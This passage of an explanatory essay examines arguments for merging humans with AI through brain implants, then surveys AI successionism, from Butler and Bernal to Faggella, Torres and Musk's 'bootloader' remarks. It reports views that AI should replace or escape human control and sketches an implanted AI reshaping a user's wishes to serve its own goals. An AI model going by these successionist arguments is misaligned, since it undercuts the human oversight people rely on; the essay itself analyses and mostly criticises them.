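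For the fourth step, Musk has offered an analogy in interviews. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives, is much less clever than the cortex, yet the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system. Musk suggests that AI could become a third layer that serves the other two. The analogy at least shows that the cleverest part of a system need not be the part that sets the system's goals.

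### Is the link really too narrow?

Musk's third step assumes that people think quickly but can only express their thoughts slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tested this using nearly a century of measurements of human performance. They estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

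Their method is to count how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. Which key a typist presses counts, and how hard she presses it does not. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because readers can often guess the next letter. This gives

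$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

To test Musk's idea that our fingers hold us back, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube first, then puts on the blindfold and turns the cube from memory, which separates looking from moving. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and a record holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits per second while hardly moving. These solvers also spend about as long looking as turning. If muscles were the main obstacle, the turning should take far longer.

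| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

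The figures vary by a factor of ten, so "10 bits" is only a rough estimate. Some of the variation probably comes from the studies' methods. Zheng and Meister give about 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speaking, which suggests that the researchers behind the two figures allowed differently for how predictable speech is. But every figure in the table is tiny compared with what the senses take in. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million.

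Zheng and Meister call Musk's view "the Musk illusion". We feel as if we have a thousand thoughts at once because we could do any of a thousand things in the next second, but in practice we have one thought after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes connected them, so they say he could use a telephone instead.

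Ten bits per second is also more useful than it sounds. Picking out one person from the eight billion alive takes only 33 bits, so three or four seconds of perfectly efficient speech would be enough. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a few words can convey a lot when both sides share a language, a history and a situation. An AI that knew its user well could therefore do more with the same 10 bits, and it could learn about the user without an implant.

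The first of two serious objections to Zheng and Meister's estimate is that it leaves out everything the nervous system does unconsciously. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times that including the signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight", and those matter more here because people would want to steer a superintelligence consciously, not by reflex.

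The more important objection is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches behaviour. Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, accepts that the speed of such a stream is an open question, but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Brains evolved to control bodies, and their timing seems to have stayed matched to muscles. Mammal brains vary several-thousandfold in volume, yet their main electrical rhythms have similar frequencies.

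Even if the doubters are wrong and an implant raises a person's rate from 10 to 100 bits per second, a computer that exchanges a trillion bits per second would still be ten billion times faster. An interface could make life much easier for its user without closing that gap. Bostrom was sceptical in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that the eye already supplies data to the brain at an impressive rate and that the slow part is making sense of the data.

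### Would a wider link keep the person in charge?

Even with a perfect link, a person needs time to think. Suppose that a task takes 100 hours, that a person must spend 5 of them making decisions, and that an AI can speed up the other 95. However fast the AI becomes, the task still takes at least 5 hours, so nobody can speed it up more than 20 times. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share $h$ of the original time has to pass through a person, and the AI does the rest $a$ times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

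$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{a}}$$

| AI's speed on its share | Person needed for 5% | Person needed for 1% | No person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 91.0 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 | no limit |

The faster AI gets, the more a company or an army gains by removing people from its work. At low speeds the gain is small. If an AI works ten times faster than a person, a firm that keeps a person for 5 percent of a task finishes it 6.9 times faster, while a rival with no people finishes it ten times faster. If the AI works a thousand times faster, a task that would take a person 100 hours takes the first firm just over 5 hours and the rival 6 minutes, so the rival can finish about 50 tasks while the first firm finishes one.

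A wider link would help if it sped up the person's share of the work. Doubling her speed would raise the limit from 20 to 40, and multiplying it by ten would raise it to 200. But the link would shorten only the time she spends communicating her decisions. If Zheng and Meister are right, she spends most of her five hours reaching those decisions, and an implant that only transmits them would barely reduce that time.

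A firm that waits for human decisions could sometimes still compete with a faster one. It could hire more people to supervise more tasks at once, which would help it build a thousand bridges but not win a single race against a faster opponent. The law or customers might also require a human signature. And waiting for a person may be worthwhile if that person makes better decisions than the AI.

In a 2025 study of human-AI teams, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Users often left out details the model needed or overlooked a correct suggestion.

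Doctors know which details matter, but they also gained little from using AI. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those who used GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases, and those who worked without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. Teams tended to do better than that partner when it was the human and worse when it was the AI.

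In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a chess tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. For some years, people cited this as proof that humans and machines were strongest together. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

All these teams communicated through screens and keyboards, so a supporter of merger could blame their results on low bandwidth between person and AI. That explanation at least partly fits the members of the public who left out details. It fits the doctors less well, because they had the cases in writing and could have pasted them into the chat. The doctors seem to have given GPT-4's answers too little weight, and more bandwidth would not obviously fix that. The studies also used models that are now old. If Vaccaro's pattern holds, stronger AI will make the person's contribution less valuable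 in more and more tasks.

An implant with many electrodes could pick up words a person is considering, movements she is preparing and feelings she has told nobody about. Jiang stresses that these are not yet her decisions. She might cancel the movement or choose another word. A system that acted at the first sign of an intention would be fast, but it would sometimes carry out an impulse she was about to reject. Waiting for her to confirm would respect her choices but bring back much of the delay.

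Researchers have already faced a simple version of this problem. Kunz and colleagues showed in 2025 that implants could decode some of the words that paralysed people said silently to themselves. To protect the participants' privacy, the team tested a system that decoded this silent speech only after the participant thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), Kurzweil said that the non-biological portion of us would be "a billion times greater than the biological". The biological brain might still choose the goals, as the limbic system does in Musk's analogy. But the limbic system and the cortex evolved together, sit in one skull and die together. An AI could keep running without its user, and if it could write to her brain as well as read from it, it could change what she wanted. She might feel in charge of a system that had shaped her wishes to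 serve its own goals. Companies could also change users' wishes this way. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, asks what people will surrender when companies become intermediaries between minds and machines.

People could stay in control of AI without a high-bandwidth brain link. The owner of a large company can direct it with a few sentences a month if her managers understand her and are loyal. A person could likewise direct a vastly faster AI by telling it what she wants, if it reliably did as she asked. The hard part is making it reliable, and this is where Musk's fourth step fails as it stands. If developers know how to build an AI that serves its users, the users can simply talk to it. If they don't, connecting it to brains gives it new ways to do harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need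 brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake.

Supporters of merging reply that brain signals might reveal disapproval or confusion that a person had not put into words, and that developers could use these signals to train AI that understood people better. This is plausible, but developers could record the signals from volunteers' brains in a laboratory without anyone merging with AI.

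Merging AI with an uploaded mind would remove the limit set by the brain's speed. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get through five hours of decisions in 18 seconds. But the uploaded person would also have to think as well as the AI, or a firm that left her out would still outcompete one that included her. Engineers might improve her mind until she could, but they would risk turning her into someone else. Uploading is also unlikely to arrive in time, since the first human emulation may be a century away.

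### What the devices can do in 2026

Neuralink is the best-known company in the field. Its surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain and connects them to a chip set in the skull. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who can move a cursor with his mind. In 2024 Neuralink said that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second on a cursor test, on which its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. That is a remarkable result for a paralysed man, but it does not exceed what people could already do with their hands.

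In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial called LINK. Pivotal trials are the large, late-stage studies that companies usually need before they can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants, and that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the new trial. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial might end. The agency has approved the trial but not the implant, which remains experimental.

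Implants can also restore communication. Neuralink reported in 2025 that Bradford Smith, its first participant with ALS, was typing using only brain signals. University teams have gone further with speech. Zheng and Meister cite one implant that turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or about 1.5 bits per second, and another that turned attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. The second is about half as fast as the fast typist and much slower than ordinary conversation. It could be life-changing for someone who cannot speak, but it would slow a healthy person down.

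Devices that need no surgery are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, volunteers reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with a headset-style interface and about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

Several newer companies want to avoid this choice between surgery and a weak signal:

- Merge Labs, which OpenAI funded in January 2026, plans to combine "biology, devices, and AI". It hopes to reach neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.
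- Conduit is training AI to turn brain signals into text, using about 10,000 hours of recordings that it says it collected from thousands of people wearing headsets.
- Aleph sends ultrasound through the skull and maps blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. In June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain.
- Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would travel from the nose to the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would then use them to read or stimulate neurons.

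Kurzweil joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that, at the announcement, Kurzweil called external devices such as smartphones a barrier that slows our access to AI, and said the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense's approach is similar to his idea of robots in the capillaries, but the company is still experimenting on mice, and the cap on display was a non-working mock-up.

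So far, brain-computer interfaces have restored lost abilities or read signals from the brain. None has given a healthy person a new mental ability or merged a human and an AI into one mind.

Supporters answer that early devices are a poor guide to what later ones could do, just as the first aeroplanes were a poor guide to jets. They are right that the hardware could improve. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain, while ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points throughout it. But this method measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by a second or more, so it would cover more of the brain without reading it any faster.

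Angle makes a better case in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He writes for Paradromics, which builds high-capacity implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, but he accepts that people make decisions at about 10 to 50 bits per second. He argues that high-capacity interfaces are still worth having, because an implant needs many electrodes to find a simple decision in noisy brain activity, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

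Angle also thinks that decisions are only part of life. He imagines a game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice takes only one bit of information, so a paralysed player could tell a robot "left" or "right" through a very simple implant. But the player would miss out on the throwing, the aiming and the fun. Paralysed people may want to feel that they are moving the robot's arm themselves, and an AI that took over most of the movement would take away some of that feeling.

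This is a strong defence of building better interfaces, and Jiang agrees that they could bring large benefits in movement, touch and the treatment of brain disorders. But it doesn't support Musk's case for safety, because Angle concedes the bottleneck that Musk wanted to remove. Musk's plan also has a deadline that medical devices don't, because healthy people would need implants good enough to change how they think before AI left them behind. Surgeons would also have to be willing to operate on them. The volunteers for LINK, by contrast, are paralysed and have few other ways to use a computer.

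## Succession by AI: what the view says and how its versions differ

If humans merge with AI too late, the most capable minds on Earth may be machines that were never human. Most people who expect such machines want to keep them under human control. Others hold the succession view, often called AI successionism. They would let AI replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and some think we ought to.

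A person can think it would be acceptable to hand the future to AI under some conditions without thinking that anyone has a duty to do it, which is a much stronger claim. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a very strong version, whose supporters see AI as our rightful heir, think it wrong even to align AI with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct as a result. But humans could lose control without going extinct. For example, AI could run every government and company while eight billion people lived comfortably and decided nothing important.

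Someone can prefer an AI successor to none without being a successionist. In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça asked which artificial beings could best preserve what is valuable about us if human extinction were imminent and irreversible. Someone who would build such beings in that situation may still think it terrible to replace people who could have gone on living.

Successionists disagree about whether the successors must continue anything human, such as particular people or a line of descent. They also disagree about what happens to the humans alive at the time, who might live alongside the successors, retire to a pleasant life without power, or die out.

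### Forecasts, fears and other reasons to want humans gone

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, distinguishes the claim that machines could replace humans from the claims that they will and that they should. He accepts that they could, doubts that they will and rejects the idea that they should. A person holds the succession view only if they think replacement would be right, or at least acceptable. Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the human era would soon end, but that forecast alone does not make him a supporter of succession.

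People who fear an AI takeover often agree with successionists about how powerful AI will become. But if engineers found a cheap and reliable way to keep AI under human control forever, people who fear a takeover would be relieved, while a committed successionist would see it as a loss for the universe.

Other people want humanity to disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes philosophical pessimists, who think human life contains too much suffering, from radical environmentalists, who think only our extinction can save what is left of nature. Most of them oppose killing. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks humanity should die out only by people choosing not to have children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement recommends the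 same for the sake of the environment. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for engineered diseases that would leave no survivors. Efilists want to end all sentient life to end suffering, but there are only a few hundred of them, according to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*.

These groups want nearly the opposite of what successionists want. For a successionist, the great disaster would be a planet where no advanced mind followed ours. An environmentalist who hopes that forests will grow back over the cities would be horrified if AIs covered the land with data centres, and an efilist would presumably think that trillions of conscious machines made things worse.

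### Butler, Bernal and Moravec

The idea of machine successors is much older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist. The letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler suggested that their usefulness to people had shaped them as natural selection shapes animals. He wrote that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks might one day become extinct like the giant reptiles.

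Butler noticed that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and thought this power would become for them what intellect had been for humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. The successors would be free of envy, greed and guilt, and would treat people as we treat horses and dogs. Butler thought domesticated humans would probably be better off than wild ones, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he pointed out that people had every reason to develop machines that could reproduce by themselves. Such machines would no longer depend on us, so they would lose their reason to be kind.

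The letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler was partly joking, and he did not recommend succession. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and he told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he meant the novel's chapter on machines only to show how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and has to choose between his body and his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive in a short cylinder, supply it with blood and connect its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal thought this might become the normal second stage of life, after 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, and last perhaps 300 to 1,000 years.

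In Bernal's next stage, people connect their brains by wire or radio until they work as one compound mind. New members replace those who die, but the memories of the dead remain in the shared mind. Eventually engineers replace the brain cells with synthetic parts and make new kinds of living matter to take over functions such as memory. Bernal wrote that the heritage of "the direct line of mankind" would dwindle and effectively disappear.

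Bernal expected only scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, to transform themselves, while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty. The transformed might settle in space and leave Earth to the old humanity as "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants never realised. If the two kinds had to share one world, he thought the better-organised beings might reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He came close to endorsing the transformation when he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", but his last chapter ends by asking whether people will turn away from such a future or learn to want it.

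Hans Moravec seems to have wanted AI to succeed humans. Besides describing the robot surgeon, his book *Mind Children* (1988) predicts intelligent machines that are not based on any person's brain. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* reports that the book predicted machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Moravec considered these machines our children because they would inherit our culture. He argued that biological inheritance preserves the wrong half of us, since our genes usually survive in our relatives while much of what we have worked to learn dies with us. On this view, an heir with a person's knowledge but not her DNA would preserve more of her than an heir with her DNA but not her knowledge. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's review of the book, describes the result as a split in the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals.

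Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world, "not oblivion", but was less clear about who would be in it. People could upload themselves and join the machines. Those who did not would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

### De Garis's Cosmists and Faggella's worthy successor

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a political conflict over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than any human. The Cosmists would not want humans to die, but they would accept the risk that artilects would exterminate us because they would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale to stop at the human level. The Terrans would oppose building artilects, and a third group would hope to turn themselves into artilects. De Garis expected the conflict to lead to a war that would kill billions.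 He was torn about which side was right but leaned towards the Cosmists.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humans ought to be willing to hand the future to it. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further. The comparison treats humanity as replaceable, since if only consciousness matters, there is no reason to preserve humans once a better carrier exists.

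The guests at his symposium wanted different outcomes. Over drinks afterwards, one biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that developers had trained AI on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

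The table sorts all these positions by what must continue and what happens to people who remain ordinary humans.

| What must continue | Coexistence | Retirement | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular people | Coexistence view, with some people enhancing themselves | Merger hope, for those who refuse to merge | The biologist's selective merger |
| A line of descent or inheritance | Coexistence view, with posthuman descendants | Bernal's human zoo; Moravec's machines at first | Moravec's machines in the end |
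| Only intelligence or value | Coexistence view, with newly built AIs | Butler's machines, as he described them | De Garis's Cosmists and Faggella's worthy successor, as an outcome they accept |

The coexistence view fills a whole column because it is about what happens to ordinary humans, and its supporters can disagree about what has to continue. They want posthumans or AIs to come into being while other people go on living beside them. It is a succession view only if AI takes the lead. Someone who wants conscious AIs to exist as equal citizens, with people keeping their share of power, is not a successionist.

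The hope of merging with AI is not strictly a succession view, because the people who merge are meant to remain leading minds. It comes closer to one if the human part of the merged system no longer makes any decisions. Under Altman and Musk's argument for merging, anyone who refuses can at best live on in a kind of retirement, no longer among the leading minds.

### From the self to the lineage to value

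A transhumanist can reach the bottom row of the table by loosening, in stages, what she thinks must survive.

She wants longer life, uploading or a merger so that she will still be there, so a brilliant machine that replaced her would be no use to her. But she also wants to change radically. If she would be happy to end up like the upload that is edited a little every year, with none of her present memories or aims, she no longer insists that her present self survive, and cares instead about a chain of minds in which each grows out of the one before.

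A chain of that kind resembles a family. Parents do not survive as their children, but most are glad to be followed by people unlike themselves. Moravec extends this feeling to machines by calling them "mind children", which inherit from us through teaching and design. Someone who shares this feeling now wants the lineage to continue, even if she is not part of it.

In the last step, only intelligence or value has to continue. This step starts from the transhumanist principle that species is irrelevant to moral standing. If her descendants were worth having because of qualities such as sentience and intelligence, their ancestry seems not to matter. A newly designed AI with the same qualities would be just as good, and one with more of them might be better.

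In a single chapter in 1929, Bernal described a brain in a cylinder, a compound mind and a dwindling line of mankind, which correspond closely to these three stages. Moravec blurred the last two when he wrote that any mind hoping for immortality has to keep adapting from within, whether it began as a mortal human or a wholly artificial creation. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes extropianism, the philosophy of Max More's circle, as the belief that we should "create or become" many kinds of posthuman mind. Someone who wants to become such a mind hopes to survive, which may not be true of someone who only wants to create one.

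Neither step follows from the one before. Most parents are happy to be outlived by their children, but very few would agree to die early to make room for them. The principle about moral standing is about how to treat an AI that exists. It does not entitle that AI to anybody else's place, just as treating all patients equally does not entitle a new patient to a current patient's bed. The AI researcher in New York kept the language of inheritance but removed almost all of its meaning. If training on human text is enough to make an AI our heir, then an AI trained on everything we wrote would be our heir even if it killed us.

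### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition, the most influential in this area, allows for AI succeeding humans but does not recommend it.

The definition does not mention humans. Suppose an AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation full of happy, creative minds. Intelligent life from Earth would still exist, because the AI is intelligent and came from Earth. Whether this was an existential disaster would depend on whether the AI had fulfilled life's potential or ruined it. The definition leaves open what that potential is, so a successionist could accept it as written.

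Bostrom also sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- in a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly;
- in a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity;
- in a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but is only a narrow sliver of what was possible and desirable;
- in a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

If people stayed as they are for the next million years, healthy and at peace, but had permanently lost the chance to become posthuman, Bostrom's scheme would still class that as a crunch, and therefore as an existential disaster. Torres told Mindplex that the original definition of an existential risk was anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilisation. That is a fair description of a crunch, but it is too narrow because the full definition also covers nuclear war and posthuman civilisations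 that go wrong.

The rest of the paper shows that Bostrom was not thinking of AI as a replacement. He described an existential risk as one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled". His list of bangs included a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Taken literally, this doesn't fit his definition of a bang, because the machine is intelligent life from Earth and it survives. Bostrom evidently assumed that such a machine would be no substitute for us. But he did not say what would make a machine a good enough substitute, which is a question successionists have tried to answer.

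Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue that we should give great weight to the far future, later went further and used "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that, under this definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction", provided it had that status and counted as our descendant. The killing would still be a horrible catastrophe. Two people who both say that we must avoid human extinction may therefore want very different futures, and only one of them may care whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

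### Torres's objection to the term

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of transhumanism, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that journalists who use the phrase "AI successionism" wrongly suggest that only a few people in Silicon Valley want something else to replace humanity. Successionists want to build new AIs that displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres says many of their opponents also want posthumans to take over, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionists and expects them to argue more and more about which kind of extinction is best.

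Torres divides the programme into two parts. People first create or become a posthuman species, and that species then replaces humanity. Torres accepts that someone can want the first without the second, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres considers it hopelessly unrealistic because ordinary humans would be obsolete in science, business and politics. They would also keep using resources that posthumans thought they could put to better use, and Torres asks why posthumans would keep us around.

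Vilaça (2026) had criticised Torres's approach that March in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to an earlier article. He accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole. Torres groups transhumanism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL and suggests that versions of them all might count as pro-extinctionist, but Vilaça says the evidence about transhumanists in the earlier article comes from two texts by Bostrom. He also objected that Torres had cited his own paper with Lavazza as an exploration of "digital eugenics", although he and Lavazza did not recommend that artificial beings replace humanity.

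Torres is right that the term "AI successionist" leaves out some people who want *Homo sapiens* to end. It doesn't cover someone who wants every human to be uploaded, with nobody left in a biological body. Critics of successionism who want this should say so.

The broader charge is harder to defend. Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, defined Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism as the normative view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species". Wanting to become posthuman does not meet that definition. In his FAQ, Bostrom asked society to respect people who remain unenhanced, and a transhumanist who agrees wants them to have that choice. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits but also carried risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would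 probably never say in public that our species should die out, and counts him as a pro-extinctionist because of what posthumans would be likely to do. If that prediction is correct, people who want posthumans are being reckless with everyone else's lives, which is a serious accusation but a different one from wanting everyone else gone.

The prediction is uncertain. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave us our share and lose almost nothing. Posthumans who did not care about us might refuse to give up even that much. Butler's machines were kind because they needed human mechanics, but posthumans would need nothing from us, so our survival would depend on their values and on whatever laws or agreements still bound them.

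How ordinary humans disappear also matters. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this theory, nothing bad would happen if everybody freely chose not to have children. The same reasoning seems to apply if everybody freely chose to become posthuman and survived the change. Torres's strongest case is therefore against futures in which people die, are forced to change, or lose the means to live as they are.

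## Who changed their minds, in which direction and why

Vox reports that AI successionism gained ground among technologists over the decade to 2026. That alone doesn't show that transhumanists changed their minds, because its supporters may have always held the view or come from outside transhumanism. To show a shift, we need people who first wanted humans to enhance themselves or merge with machines, and who later accepted AI replacing humans. A few prominent figures have left enough dated statements to check whether they made this change.

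### Musk and the bootloader

Elon Musk has the best-known record. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable". Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces the worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. Musk said he wanted a colony on Mars so humanity could survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars, and Musk had no answer.

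Musk wanted humans to remain part of the future when he quarrelled with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He often stayed at Page's house, and they talked about the future of AI dozens of times. Musk retold the story to *Tablet* magazine in December 2026, in an interview that 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates into Chinese. At his birthday party in California's Napa Valley, Musk said that the future had to include humans and not just machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who gives a being less moral weight only because of its species. Musk asked Page which team he was on.

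The physicist Max Tegmark described Page's side of the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, says that in Tegmark's account Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. The accounts of the quarrel, none of them from Page, disagree about the date. Vox dates the quarrel to 2015, Price dates Page's argument to 2017, and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the party in 2013. Musk says the quarrel led him to help found OpenAI, which launched in December 2015. If he is right, 2017 is too late.

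Page doesn't seem to have shifted either. In 2013 he announced Calico, a Google company that studies ageing, so he was backing research into longer human lives around the time he defended machine successors.

After the quarrel, Musk put his hopes in merging. He founded Neuralink in 2016 and, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He still expected the bootloader outcome, though. In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he called humans "the biological bootloader for AI, effectively" and said that merging with AI was the best case.

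On 2 April 2025 Musk posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", without the "hope" he had expressed in the earlier version. Arena Magazine interprets this as Musk giving up, with some awe at what was coming, after a decade of trying to save the human future. That may be right, but the post only makes a forecast, and people leave things out of short posts. In July 2026 he gave the forecast a timescale, telling The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, according to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026).

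The post that caused the most alarm came three months later, shortly after President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how Musk adopted the term on 4 October and agreed to rename one of his companies to match. When another user remarked that Musk had been calling AI "SI" in 2014, Musk replied on 5 October that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

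Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several of their reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) is milder, reporting that Musk now described what he had once warned about as a possible success but was still concerned about safety. The post could also be read as a joke about his own most famous line on AI, since the other user probably had that line in mind.

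Musk's post can't be only a joke, because he called the outcome a success, whereas in 2014 he had hoped to avoid it. But he didn't say in the post what happens to the humans. Arena Magazine points out that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up, though the program has nothing left to do. The metaphor is therefore as consistent with a comfortable retirement for humans as with their extinction, and Musk's longer statements are better evidence of which he wants.

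He gave two long interviews in the following weeks. On 20 October, in a conversation with Isaacson that 虎嗅网 also translated, he said that humans could not expect to stay in control of machines that were a million times smarter. He expected superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He planned to build AI that is curious and seeks the truth, hoping it would find human civilisation worth preserving.

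In the *Tablet* interview, the host asked whether it was a tragedy if humans were only a bootloader. Musk answered that humans should remain as a safety backstop, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth. He also criticised people who think the planet would be better with nobody on it. He most liked the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs look after humans and help them flourish. Both translations are edited, so they are a guide to his position but not to his exact words.

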